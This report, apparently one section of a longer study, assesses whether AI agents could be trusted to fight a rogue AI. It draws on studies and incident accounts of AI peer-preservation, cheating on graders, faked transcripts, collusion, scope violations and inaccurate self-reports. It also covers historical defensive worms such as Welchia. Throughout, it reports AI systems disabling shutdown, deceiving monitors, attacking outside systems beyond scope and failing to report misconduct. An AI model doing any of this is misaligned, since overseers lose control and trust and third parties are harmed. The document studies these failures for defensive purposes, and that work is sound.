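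- Their developers used the same training method. If rewarding a model for passing automated tests teaches it to cheat on them, the same rewards could teach another model to cheat.
- One company built both, so the same staff ran the same safety checks and may have overlooked the same problem.
- One model's output served as training material for the other, which may have picked up its faults.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had sent more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to stop them, the defenders would have run on the same model as some of the attackers.

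### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training method is flawed. A flawed method produces a misaligned system half the time, and a sound one does so 2% of the time. Before anything has gone wrong, the chance that one particular system is misaligned is:

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%

Then a system made with this method goes rogue. The chance that the method is flawed rises from 10% to 0.05 / 0.068, or about 73.5%. So the chance that a second system from the same method is misaligned is now:

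0.735 × 0.5 + 0.265 × 0.02 ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If defenders use a system built by a completely independent method, its chance of being misaligned is still 6.8%, because the first system's failure is not evidence about it. Real methods are rarely that independent. If there is a 50% chance that the two methods are the same in the ways that affect alignment, the second system's chance of being misaligned is about 22%, halfway between 6.8% and the chance for a system built by the same method.

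The result also depends on how much people trusted the method beforehand. If they had put the chance that the method was flawed at 1%, the first system's failure would raise the second system's chance of failing from about 2.5% to 12%. If they had put it at 50%, the second system's chance of failing would rise from 26% to 48%.

Independence matters even more when one AI checks another, as in Vermeer's idea of pairing a hunter/killer AI with a guardrail AI. The worst case is that both are misaligned:

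| Method behind the defending AI | Method behind the AI that checks it | Chance that both are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the rogue AI | Same as the rogue AI | 18% |
| Same as the rogue AI | Independent | 2.5% |
| Independent | Same as the defending AI | 2.5% |
| Independent | Independent of both | 0.5% |

Changing only the checker cuts the risk by a factor of about seven. This is useful if the only AI capable of fighting the rogue one comes from the same developer, because defenders may still get the checker elsewhere.

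A good track record can lower the risk too. If defenders knew that three earlier systems built with the same method were aligned, and a fourth then went rogue, the chance of a fifth doing the same would be about 15% instead of 37%. But they would have to know that the three were aligned, not just that nobody had caught them misbehaving. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models behind the July attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so anyone who judged those models in June by their public record would have been misled.

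### Do different models make the same mistakes?

There are too few known rogue AIs for anyone to measure how often misalignment in one system goes with misalignment in another. Researchers have instead measured how often language models give the same wrong answer, which is easier. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

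| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Stanford's Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement | 42% | 60% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models. On Helm, a pair's agreement rose by about 2 percentage points if the models came from the same company, and by about 13.5 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were about 7 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy. Defenders will probably want the most accurate models available, so they may get less independence than they expect by using a second model from another company.

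They may also be unable to tell which models are related. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Some of the agreement might come from errors in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, but they judged those ratings against human ratings, which could be wrong too.

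The study also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from its own company. Similarly, an AI that checks a defending AI's conclusions could approve an error if both misread a log in the same way.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

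However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. So it may be better to let any one model raise an alarm than to have them all vote on whether a program belongs to the rogue AI, though people would then have to deal with more false alarms.

These studies measure errors of knowledge and judgment, which are only loosely related to misalignment. Two models can share a misconception about Colombian law without both being inclined to escape. The results apply more directly to a defending AI that is honest but mistaken, since several such systems could overlook the same intruder.

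### Passing a trait from one model to the next

Developers sometimes train new models on text that older models wrote. If the older model cheats in its sample answers, the new one may learn to cheat, but engineers might notice the bad examples and remove them. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggested that a trait could also pass through text in which nobody would see it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how subliminal learning works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in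 one of Google's Gemma models.

If misalignment can pass in this way, filtering the training text won't stop it. But in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher and student shared a base model. The results therefore give much more reason to worry about models built on the same base model as the rogue AI than about a model that another company built from scratch.

The effect might also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, developers may avoid the problem by training the whole model. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so its findings are less conclusive for OpenAI's models.

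Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research model in the July attack passed any of its traits to other models. The company could have used it to generate their training data, and METR had no mandate to investigate whether it did. OpenAI says it has since deactivated and encrypted the model. That prevents new models from learning from it, but it wouldn't change any that already had.

### Would one AI shut down another?

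A defending AI that doesn't share the rogue AI's aims might still protect it. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this in situations where obeying an instruction would lead to another AI being shut down. *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one of these situations, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Google's Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

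*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another AI. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply, and copied the other AI's weights elsewhere. Nobody had told them to protect it, and they had only learned about their past dealings with it. The models came from American and Chinese companies and included GLM 4.7, a predecessor of the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in July.

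The behaviour was more common towards AIs that had been cooperative, with rates as high as 99%, but it also occurred towards uncooperative ones. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to grade another AI's work. Sometimes it pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, then altered the scores when it thought they weren't. A defending AI that behaved this way could pass a supervised trial and then spare the rogue AI during the real operation.

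The cause is unclear. According to another Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, might have a general aversion to harming others, or might have "something resembling AI solidarity".

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, gives some evidence against solidarity. It confirmed that the behaviour exists and that past relations affect it. But the models protected a human employee who might lose their job about as much as an AI that might be shut down, with no significant difference. In one family of open-weight models, the behaviour generally declined with model size, though not steadily.

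If the models are just reluctant to harm anyone, defenders might overcome that reluctance by telling the defending AI how many people the rogue AI is hurting. These tests don't show whether that would work. An uncooperative colleague is very different from an AI that is attacking hospitals, so the rates could be much lower in an emergency. A rogue AI could try to raise them by first helping the defending AI.

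Potter and colleagues also found that models resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another AI was present. Defenders who deploy several AI systems together may therefore find them harder to switch off afterwards than a single one.

### What the agents did in July

In the July intrusion, AI agents met one another outside a designed test of cooperation and turned the service that supplied their software packages into a message board. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

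METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That group therefore accounts for only about 50 of the other 500 agents, which did not take part. Most of the rest had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived later, so the 500 should not all be counted as refusals. Agents that never touched Hugging Face could still help find ways to cheat on the test, which was much of the board's activity before the attack.

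METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Such objections rarely limited the agents' actions. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

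None of the agents reported the attack to a human. METR used an AI system to search about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, where the readers were mostly other agents involved in the misconduct.

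If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99^700, or about 0.09%. So either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or their decisions were strongly correlated. Both are plausible because the agents were mostly copies of one model. Adding more copies is therefore a poor way to get a whistle-blower, though giving the agents an obvious way to report might have helped.

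Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that others could learn how the grader worked. One reluctant volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." Self-interest was a more common motive, at least in the attack itself. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. The system found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

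This is strong evidence that copies of one model can fail together on a large scale, but weaker evidence about what a defending AI would do. The agents had similar tasks and were all trying to fool the same grader, whereas a defending AI would have orders to stop the others. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases. But some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour wasn't confined to the research model.

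### Would AIs cooperate against people?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently advanced AIs would cooperate with one another against people. He thinks it would be overconfident to expect humans to stop a group of much smarter AIs from cooperating if all of the AIs would benefit. He doesn't claim to have a proof, and he accepts that some possible group of such AIs would include one that betrayed the others. But he says that making the betrayal useful to humanity would be a separate problem.

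A rogue AI and a misaligned defending AI might both benefit if people couldn't switch them off. Both would lose computing power by fighting. They could instead divide the available machines between them, while the defending AI deleted a few unimportant copies of the rogue AI and reported good progress.

Drexler replied to this kind of argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* presents an adapted version of his reply. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely selfish AI. He argues that successful collusion is harder to arrange among systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles, so people can design a group in which it is unlikely to work. He concludes that collusion among AI systems that only answer questions "can readily be avoided".

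Suppose defenders separately ask several AI systems whether a suspicious program is a copy of the rogue AI. To protect the rogue AI, the systems would all have to give the same false answer without conferring, because one honest answer would expose the rest. If each has an independent 30% chance of telling the truth, five will all lie about 17% of the time, and ten about 3% of the time. If they are copies that always answer alike, all ten will lie 70% of the time, the same rate as a single system.

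Drexler's argument seems sound for analysis, where defenders can choose many different systems and keep them apart. It is less reassuring about pursuing a rogue AI, which may depend on a single defending AI that is able to follow it. In that case, nobody else might be able to notice a deal between the two. The studies of shared errors also suggest that defenders may have trouble finding systems that are different enough, although systems can make the same mistake in an exam much more easily than they can coordinate a lie.

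The July agents are a problem for both sides of this dispute. They began cooperating within hours, though they were far from the superhuman AIs that Yudkowsky has in mind. They weren't the varied group that Drexler recommends, so their behaviour doesn't refute him, but some of them cooperated at their own expense, which is awkward for his argument. Making collusion a losing strategy will deter a self-interested AI, but it may not deter one that is willing to lose.

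### How a rogue AI could subvert the defending one

A defending AI that is aligned and completely independent of the rogue AI can still end up working for it. The rogue AI might persuade it to change sides, give it false evidence, forge orders from its supervisors, or break into the computers it runs on. There is no report of the July agents doing any of this to a defending AI, but they did similar things to one another and to their own records.

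Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others that had little time left and pressuring them to run risky experiments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator. A rogue AI could try to recruit a defending AI in the same way.

The agents also learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of them. All the cases it noticed were small, obvious tests meant to fool the grader rather than human investigators, but METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. A defending AI that relied on such records might clear the wrong machine or delete the wrong program.

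After one attacking agent accidentally impersonated another, some of the attackers began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had signed 429 messages, although one agent appears to have accepted a signature without checking it. Defenders could sign their own orders in the same way, which would help the defending AI ignore forged commands but not misleading text in the rogue AI's logs and code.

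METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to know whether an AI analyst is reliable. Three people had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies from the model but says it "cannot rule out" that it lied, and worries that reading about agents colluding could have made the model more likely to collude.

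But the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because the agent had approval from the message board, though that approval came from the other agents.

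METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used for its analysis, was less likely to share the attackers' faults because it came from a different company.

If the defending AI is an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, a rogue AI could also download the same model, test messages on its own copy until one misled it, and leave that message where the defending AI would read it. Defenders can make this harder by using a closed model, unless the rogue AI has stolen that model's weights or, like some of the July agents, already runs on them.

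## Do capable AI agents stay within the limits set for them?

Capable AI agents usually, but not always, stay within their authorised scope, which is the set of systems they may touch and the actions they may take. Agents stayed within scope in most runs of a July 2026 cyber test by AISI, the British government's AI testing body, but exceeded it in some. In other tests that year, agents broke into the systems of outside organisations. A defending AI might well exceed its scope too, because it would work under similar conditions.

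### Why a defence would resemble a test

Testers measure the limits of a model's hacking ability by giving it a hard task, letting it work alone, and switching off its safety filters, as OpenAI did before the July intrusion. An AI sent to fight a rogue AI would need similar conditions, along with strong hacking skills and probably an internet connection. Hugging Face found in July that ordinary guardrails can hinder a defender.

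AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that these filters, which stop malicious users, should also block hacking that a model starts on its own initiative. Defenders who switch them off so that their AI can fight therefore remove one of the safeguards against that AI hacking everyone else's computers.

AI companies often point out, correctly, that such tests don't reflect how people normally use their models, but an emergency deployment wouldn't be normal use either.

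### 122 runs with internet access

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks, which it had seven models attack in a total of 122 runs. The agents could use the internet, so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Nearly all of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5:

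| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were part of a single agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

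One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. It may have done so only because the token was useful, not to cooperate with the other agent. But defenders who choose an AI from a different company than the rogue AI's may not keep the two independent, because one company's agent can use what another's leaves in public.

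AISI found out on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

Both the models and the test contributed to this. AISI had made a mistake in some of the prompts that made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had all the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but it didn't explain what they could use the internet for. AISI says it hadn't been clear before that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

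People deploying a defending AI could easily leave a similar gap, because they would be writing its instructions in a hurry for a situation nobody had faced before.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, would do this kind of thing. This time AISI used language models to simulate the whole exercise, including the results of every action, so nobody outside could be harmed. AISI again switched off the model's filters and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. All such attacks were outside the scope of the task.

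Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a prohibited supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Greater skill could explain some of the increase, since a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models did.

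Clearer instructions helped a lot. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when AISI told Astra that anything not on a list was out of scope, completed attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs (52%) to 4 in 49 (8%). An 8% rate is still high for a model that has just received an explicit list, and with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

Defenders working inside one company's network could give their AI a list like this. That would be much harder if they were pursuing a rogue AI across other people's networks, because the list would go out of date whenever the rogue AI moved. Somebody would have to keep extending the list or let the defending AI decide what belonged on it.

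Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Supervisors with hundreds of requests to answer during a crisis might be tempted to set up a similar reply.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra sometimes noticed it was in a simulation. It might have attacked more often because it thought nothing was real, or less often because it suspected a test. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack real projects, though AISI thinks the model might try.

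### Why OpenAI's test gave the opposite result

OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would exceed its scope when facing a difficult or impossible task, using an evaluation based on lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0% of the time. In AISI's test, however, Astra looked far worse than Sol.

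Both results could be right. The two tests put the models in different situations, and a company that has just had an embarrassing incident has a strong reason to train its next model to avoid a repeat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

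*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that flags for less serious behaviour were almost exactly as common as before. It argues that this is a sign of "whack-a-mole" training, which suppresses the failures developers know about and leaves the underlying misalignment in place. The post also argues that the result is difficult to explain any other way. That seems too strong, because minor flags might include a lot of ambiguous behaviour that is hard to train away and doesn't matter much. But AISI's result fits the whack-a-mole theory, since Astra did well on a test modelled on one incident and badly on a different kind of violation.

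AISI's result is probably the more important of the two for emergency defence, because a rogue AI could deliberately put the defending AI in situations that its developers had never tested.

### Real incidents

Some of the real break-ins began with a mistake by the testers. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI and other companies, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one exercise, the name of the fictional target happened to match a real domain. The model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there, apparently treating the site as its assigned target in the simulation. The main cause was therefore the misconfigured test. OpenAI says Irregular has reported related incidents involving other companies' models in the same environment.

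Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its cyber tests. Help Net Security puts this down to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet. That explains how the models could reach the organisations, but how far they were also at fault depends on whether they could tell that the systems were real.

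AISI's list of recent cases includes an August news report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. AISI groups this case with incidents in which the prompt asked the model only to complete an evaluation, which suggests that the model was at least partly responsible. AISI doesn't say whether the test was also misconfigured.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists this among incidents during testing but does not say whether the model, the test or both caused it.

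The misconfigurations are still worrying, even though engineers can correct a badly configured test more easily than a misaligned model. Specialists with time to prepare made these errors, and defenders setting up an AI during an attack would probably make more.

AISI made another setup error even after tightening its security. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the error gave two models more access to a simulated company network than the researchers had intended. The models had no internet access this time, so the error could do much less harm. They completed the attack in all 23 uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models best able to fight a rogue AI could therefore also do the most damage if they exceeded their limits.

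### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Financial Express, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes carried out tasks without the user's permission or used outside tools in ways that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and for accurately reporting what it had done.

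OpenAI planned to train the underlying system further and investigate the causes. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems and resumed only recently, after cutting off their internet access.

GPT-6.2 doesn't seem to have solved the whole problem. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This matters because poor reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, though GPT-6.2 may still report its work much better than GPT-6.1 did. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects test results to become more misleading over time, and infers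 from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground.

OpenAI could wait nearly two months for a better model. Waiting would be much harder for defenders while a rogue AI was spreading, especially if the model that failed its tests was also the most capable one they had.

### Would anyone notice a violation?

An agent that exceeds its limits may not report it. AISI tests models for "cheating", which Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. The models didn't reliably admit it when AISI asked.

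Supervisors can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but the cheating often didn't appear there either. Written reasoning may be getting less useful as evidence. When OpenAI told models to alter their reasoning in some way, Astra did so in 60.9% of cases when the passage was about a thousand tokens (roughly, pieces of words) long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning.

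Supervisors would have to watch what a defending AI does as well as what it writes. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers both and alerts people who can stop the work. But a defending AI would be allowed to break into machines and delete programs, so a monitor might have trouble telling violations from permitted actions.

### Rare violations in thousands of runs

Most of AISI's 122 runs stayed in scope, and the tests were built to be difficult and permissive. A well-instructed model with its safeguards on would presumably break its limits much less often. But defenders might run thousands of agents at once, in which case even rare violations would matter.

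Suppose an agent violates its scope once in every 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent. Over 5,000 runs, it would commit five violations on average. The chance that it would commit none is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

| Number of runs | Expected violations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is hypothetical and much lower than the rates in AISI's tests. If agents violated their scope 8% of the time, as Astra did under the clearer instructions, 5,000 runs would produce about 400 violations.

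Defenders would also struggle to show that the rate was as low as one in 1,000. They would need about 3,000 test runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate was below that, because a system with a rate of exactly one in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of completing them all without one (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The tests would also have to resemble the real operation.

Monitoring could reduce the harm considerably. If it stopped 90% of violations in time, the expected number that got through in 5,000 runs would fall from five to 0.5, with a 39% chance of at least one. A violation that got through might do little damage, as was the case with most of the actions AISI recorded in July. But AISI says that in several of those cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. A single violation could be enough to cause a second failure if it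 involved a defending agent copying itself to a machine outside its supervisors' control.

Assuming that the agents fail independently is also optimistic, because copies of one model tend to share flaws. In the extreme case, the same trigger would make all 5,000 agents violate their limits together. The average would still be five violations per operation, but 999 out of 1,000 operations would have none and the other would have 5,000. Defenders could then use the system many times without a violation before every copy failed at once.

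## Have rushed countermeasures repeated the harm they were meant to stop?

Some rushed countermeasures have repeated the harm they were meant to stop. In 2003 a program called Welchia spread across the internet, deleting another harmful program, and disrupted some networks more than the program it was removing. In 1942 a vaccine meant to protect American soldiers from yellow fever infected many of them with hepatitis B. Other emergency measures, including some developed very quickly, did no comparable harm. These safer measures had strict limits on what they could do, or their developers saved time without skipping the important tests.

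These cases are useful for showing how haste causes harm and which kinds of haste are safer. We can't use them to estimate how often rushed countermeasures go wrong, because people tend to remember the failures.

### Reaper and Creeper

Reaper, one of the earliest programs to hunt another across a network, did no harm. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) recounts that Bob Thomas of the research company BBN wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself. Reaper then moved through the network, looking for copies of Creeper and shutting them down.

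Tomlinson described the work decades later in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. Creeper was a demonstration, and the collaborators who ran the other computers had agreed to install the software that let programs move between machines. At most 28 sites could have received Creeper, so Reaper could keep a list and visit them all. Tomlinson said Creeper never caused any unintended problems.

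Even so, Reaper had "the problem of knowing when its job was finished", because a break in the network could have hidden a copy. A hunter/killer AI would have the same problem across millions of machines, and its target would be trying to hide.

Reaper is weak evidence about emergencies, because nobody was in a hurry. Tomlinson wrote it for the satisfaction of having done it. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could clear viruses from today's networks, he said he had thought about it for 45 seconds and it didn't seem practical.

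### The worm that crashed 100 computers

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. Shoch and Hupp built several at a Xerox research centre in California to use more than 100 computers that often stood idle at night. They were careful to limit what the worms could do. A worm could send an idle machine a request to load a copy but couldn't force it to, and it contained no code for writing to a disk, so it couldn't damage anyone's files.

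One night the researchers left a small worm running as a test. By morning, dozens of machines had crashed. The researchers suspected that one copy had picked up an error while moving between machines, so it crashed each new computer it reached and then searched for another. Some of the computers were in locked rooms where nobody could switch them off.

The researchers stopped every copy by broadcasting a shutdown signal, which they had built in because of a vague worry that something like this might happen. It worked immediately, although it left 100 dead machines around the building.

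They also found that a break in the network could make a worm grow. Suppose a worm has two parts, and someone disconnects the cable between them. Each part registers the other as failed and starts a replacement, so there are four parts when the connection returns. If defenders released self-copying programs, such as digital vermin, and then restricted the internet to contain the rogue AI, they might cause the same growth on a much larger scale.

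After this early trouble, the worms ran without faults, one of them for more than a month. Shoch and Hupp had learned to control them, but in a single building, with willing users and plenty of time to practise.

### Welchia

Welchia, also known as Nachi, had none of these advantages. It appeared in August 2003 in response to Blaster, a worm that got into Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft already had a patch. *Nachi to the Rescue?* (Griffith, 2004) reports that Blaster began spreading 26 days after the flaw was publicly announced, and that Welchia followed a week later.

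On each computer it entered, Welchia went through roughly these steps:

1. It checked whether the machine already had a copy of Welchia, and quit if so.
2. It installed itself.
3. It stopped Blaster and deleted it.
4. It checked the date, and removed itself if the year 2004 had begun.
5. It downloaded Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the computer.
6. It looked for other computers to infect.

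Welchia did most of its damage in the last step, when it searched for new targets. It first sent each possible target a "ping", a short message that checks whether a machine is switched on. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) explains that Blaster had searched for victims fairly slowly, while Welchia's faulty search routine sent pings so fast that it flooded the local network. So Welchia could repair a computer and then use it to clog the network for everyone else.

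CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported long queues at Vancouver airport after Welchia, a supposed cure for the Blaster worm, disrupted Air Canada's reservation system and staff had to check passengers in by hand. In Kentucky, Welchia interfered with state computers that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid. The security company Symantec raised its threat rating from level 2 to level 4 and said that Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

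Welchia's best-known victim was the US Navy. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), web services on 50,000 PCs came almost to a standstill. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver, writing that week in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), passed on a report that three-quarters of the Navy and Marine Corps network had been unusable, and called it the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the network had about 97,000 users at the time, so 50,000 PCs would be roughly half of it. The Navy contained the worm by the middle of the week without having to shut the network down.

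Welchia may not have been a well-meant countermeasure. Symantec wrote of its "original intent" as if its author had meant to help, but Weaver and Ellis point out that it also left a hidden way into each machine. They think its author had it install the patch mainly to keep other intruders out, and remove Blaster because Blaster made the computers unstable. If they are right, Welchia shows little about how conscientious defenders behave in a hurry. It is still good evidence about self-spreading repairs, because a faulty search routine floods a network regardless of its author's intent.

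Welchia also came too late to do much good. The number of machines spreading Blaster began to fall within about eight hours of the outbreak, as people patched or disconnected them, and had levelled off by the time Welchia appeared. Blaster was still infecting computers a year later.

### The Navy's caution

The Navy's experience with Welchia suggests that more testing is not always safer, because it delays fixes. The Navy had already had Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both Blaster and Welchia used for about a month, but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. In the meantime, it relied on antivirus software that recognised Blaster but not Welchia.

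Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty, "Usually, [caution] rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." He wished the Navy had released the patch two days earlier.

Welchia's author probably tested too little, and the Navy tested for slightly too long. The author's mistake was riskier because nobody could recall Welchia, whereas the Navy could have stopped installing Microsoft's patch on its own computers if it had turned out to be faulty.

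### An end date is not an off switch

Welchia's end date did work. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* told staff and students in advance that the worm would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004. On one network, about 30,000 different machines had attacked a monitoring computer by the time the worm began removing itself, and the attacks then dropped sharply, according to *Strategies of Computer Worms* (2005).

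Van Dussen had been tracking the worm since August, and in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* (2004) he estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines before its timer went off. This is one network operator's rough figure, but if it is close to right, the timer removed far more copies than administrators did.

Even so, Welchia appeared 136 days before its end date and did its worst damage in the first few days. The timer limited how long the harm could last but not how bad it could get, and nobody could bring the date forward. The stop signal at Xerox avoided that wait, but it relied on every copy being able to receive it. A defending AI that copied itself would need both a signal to stop it at once and a timer for any copies the signal missed.

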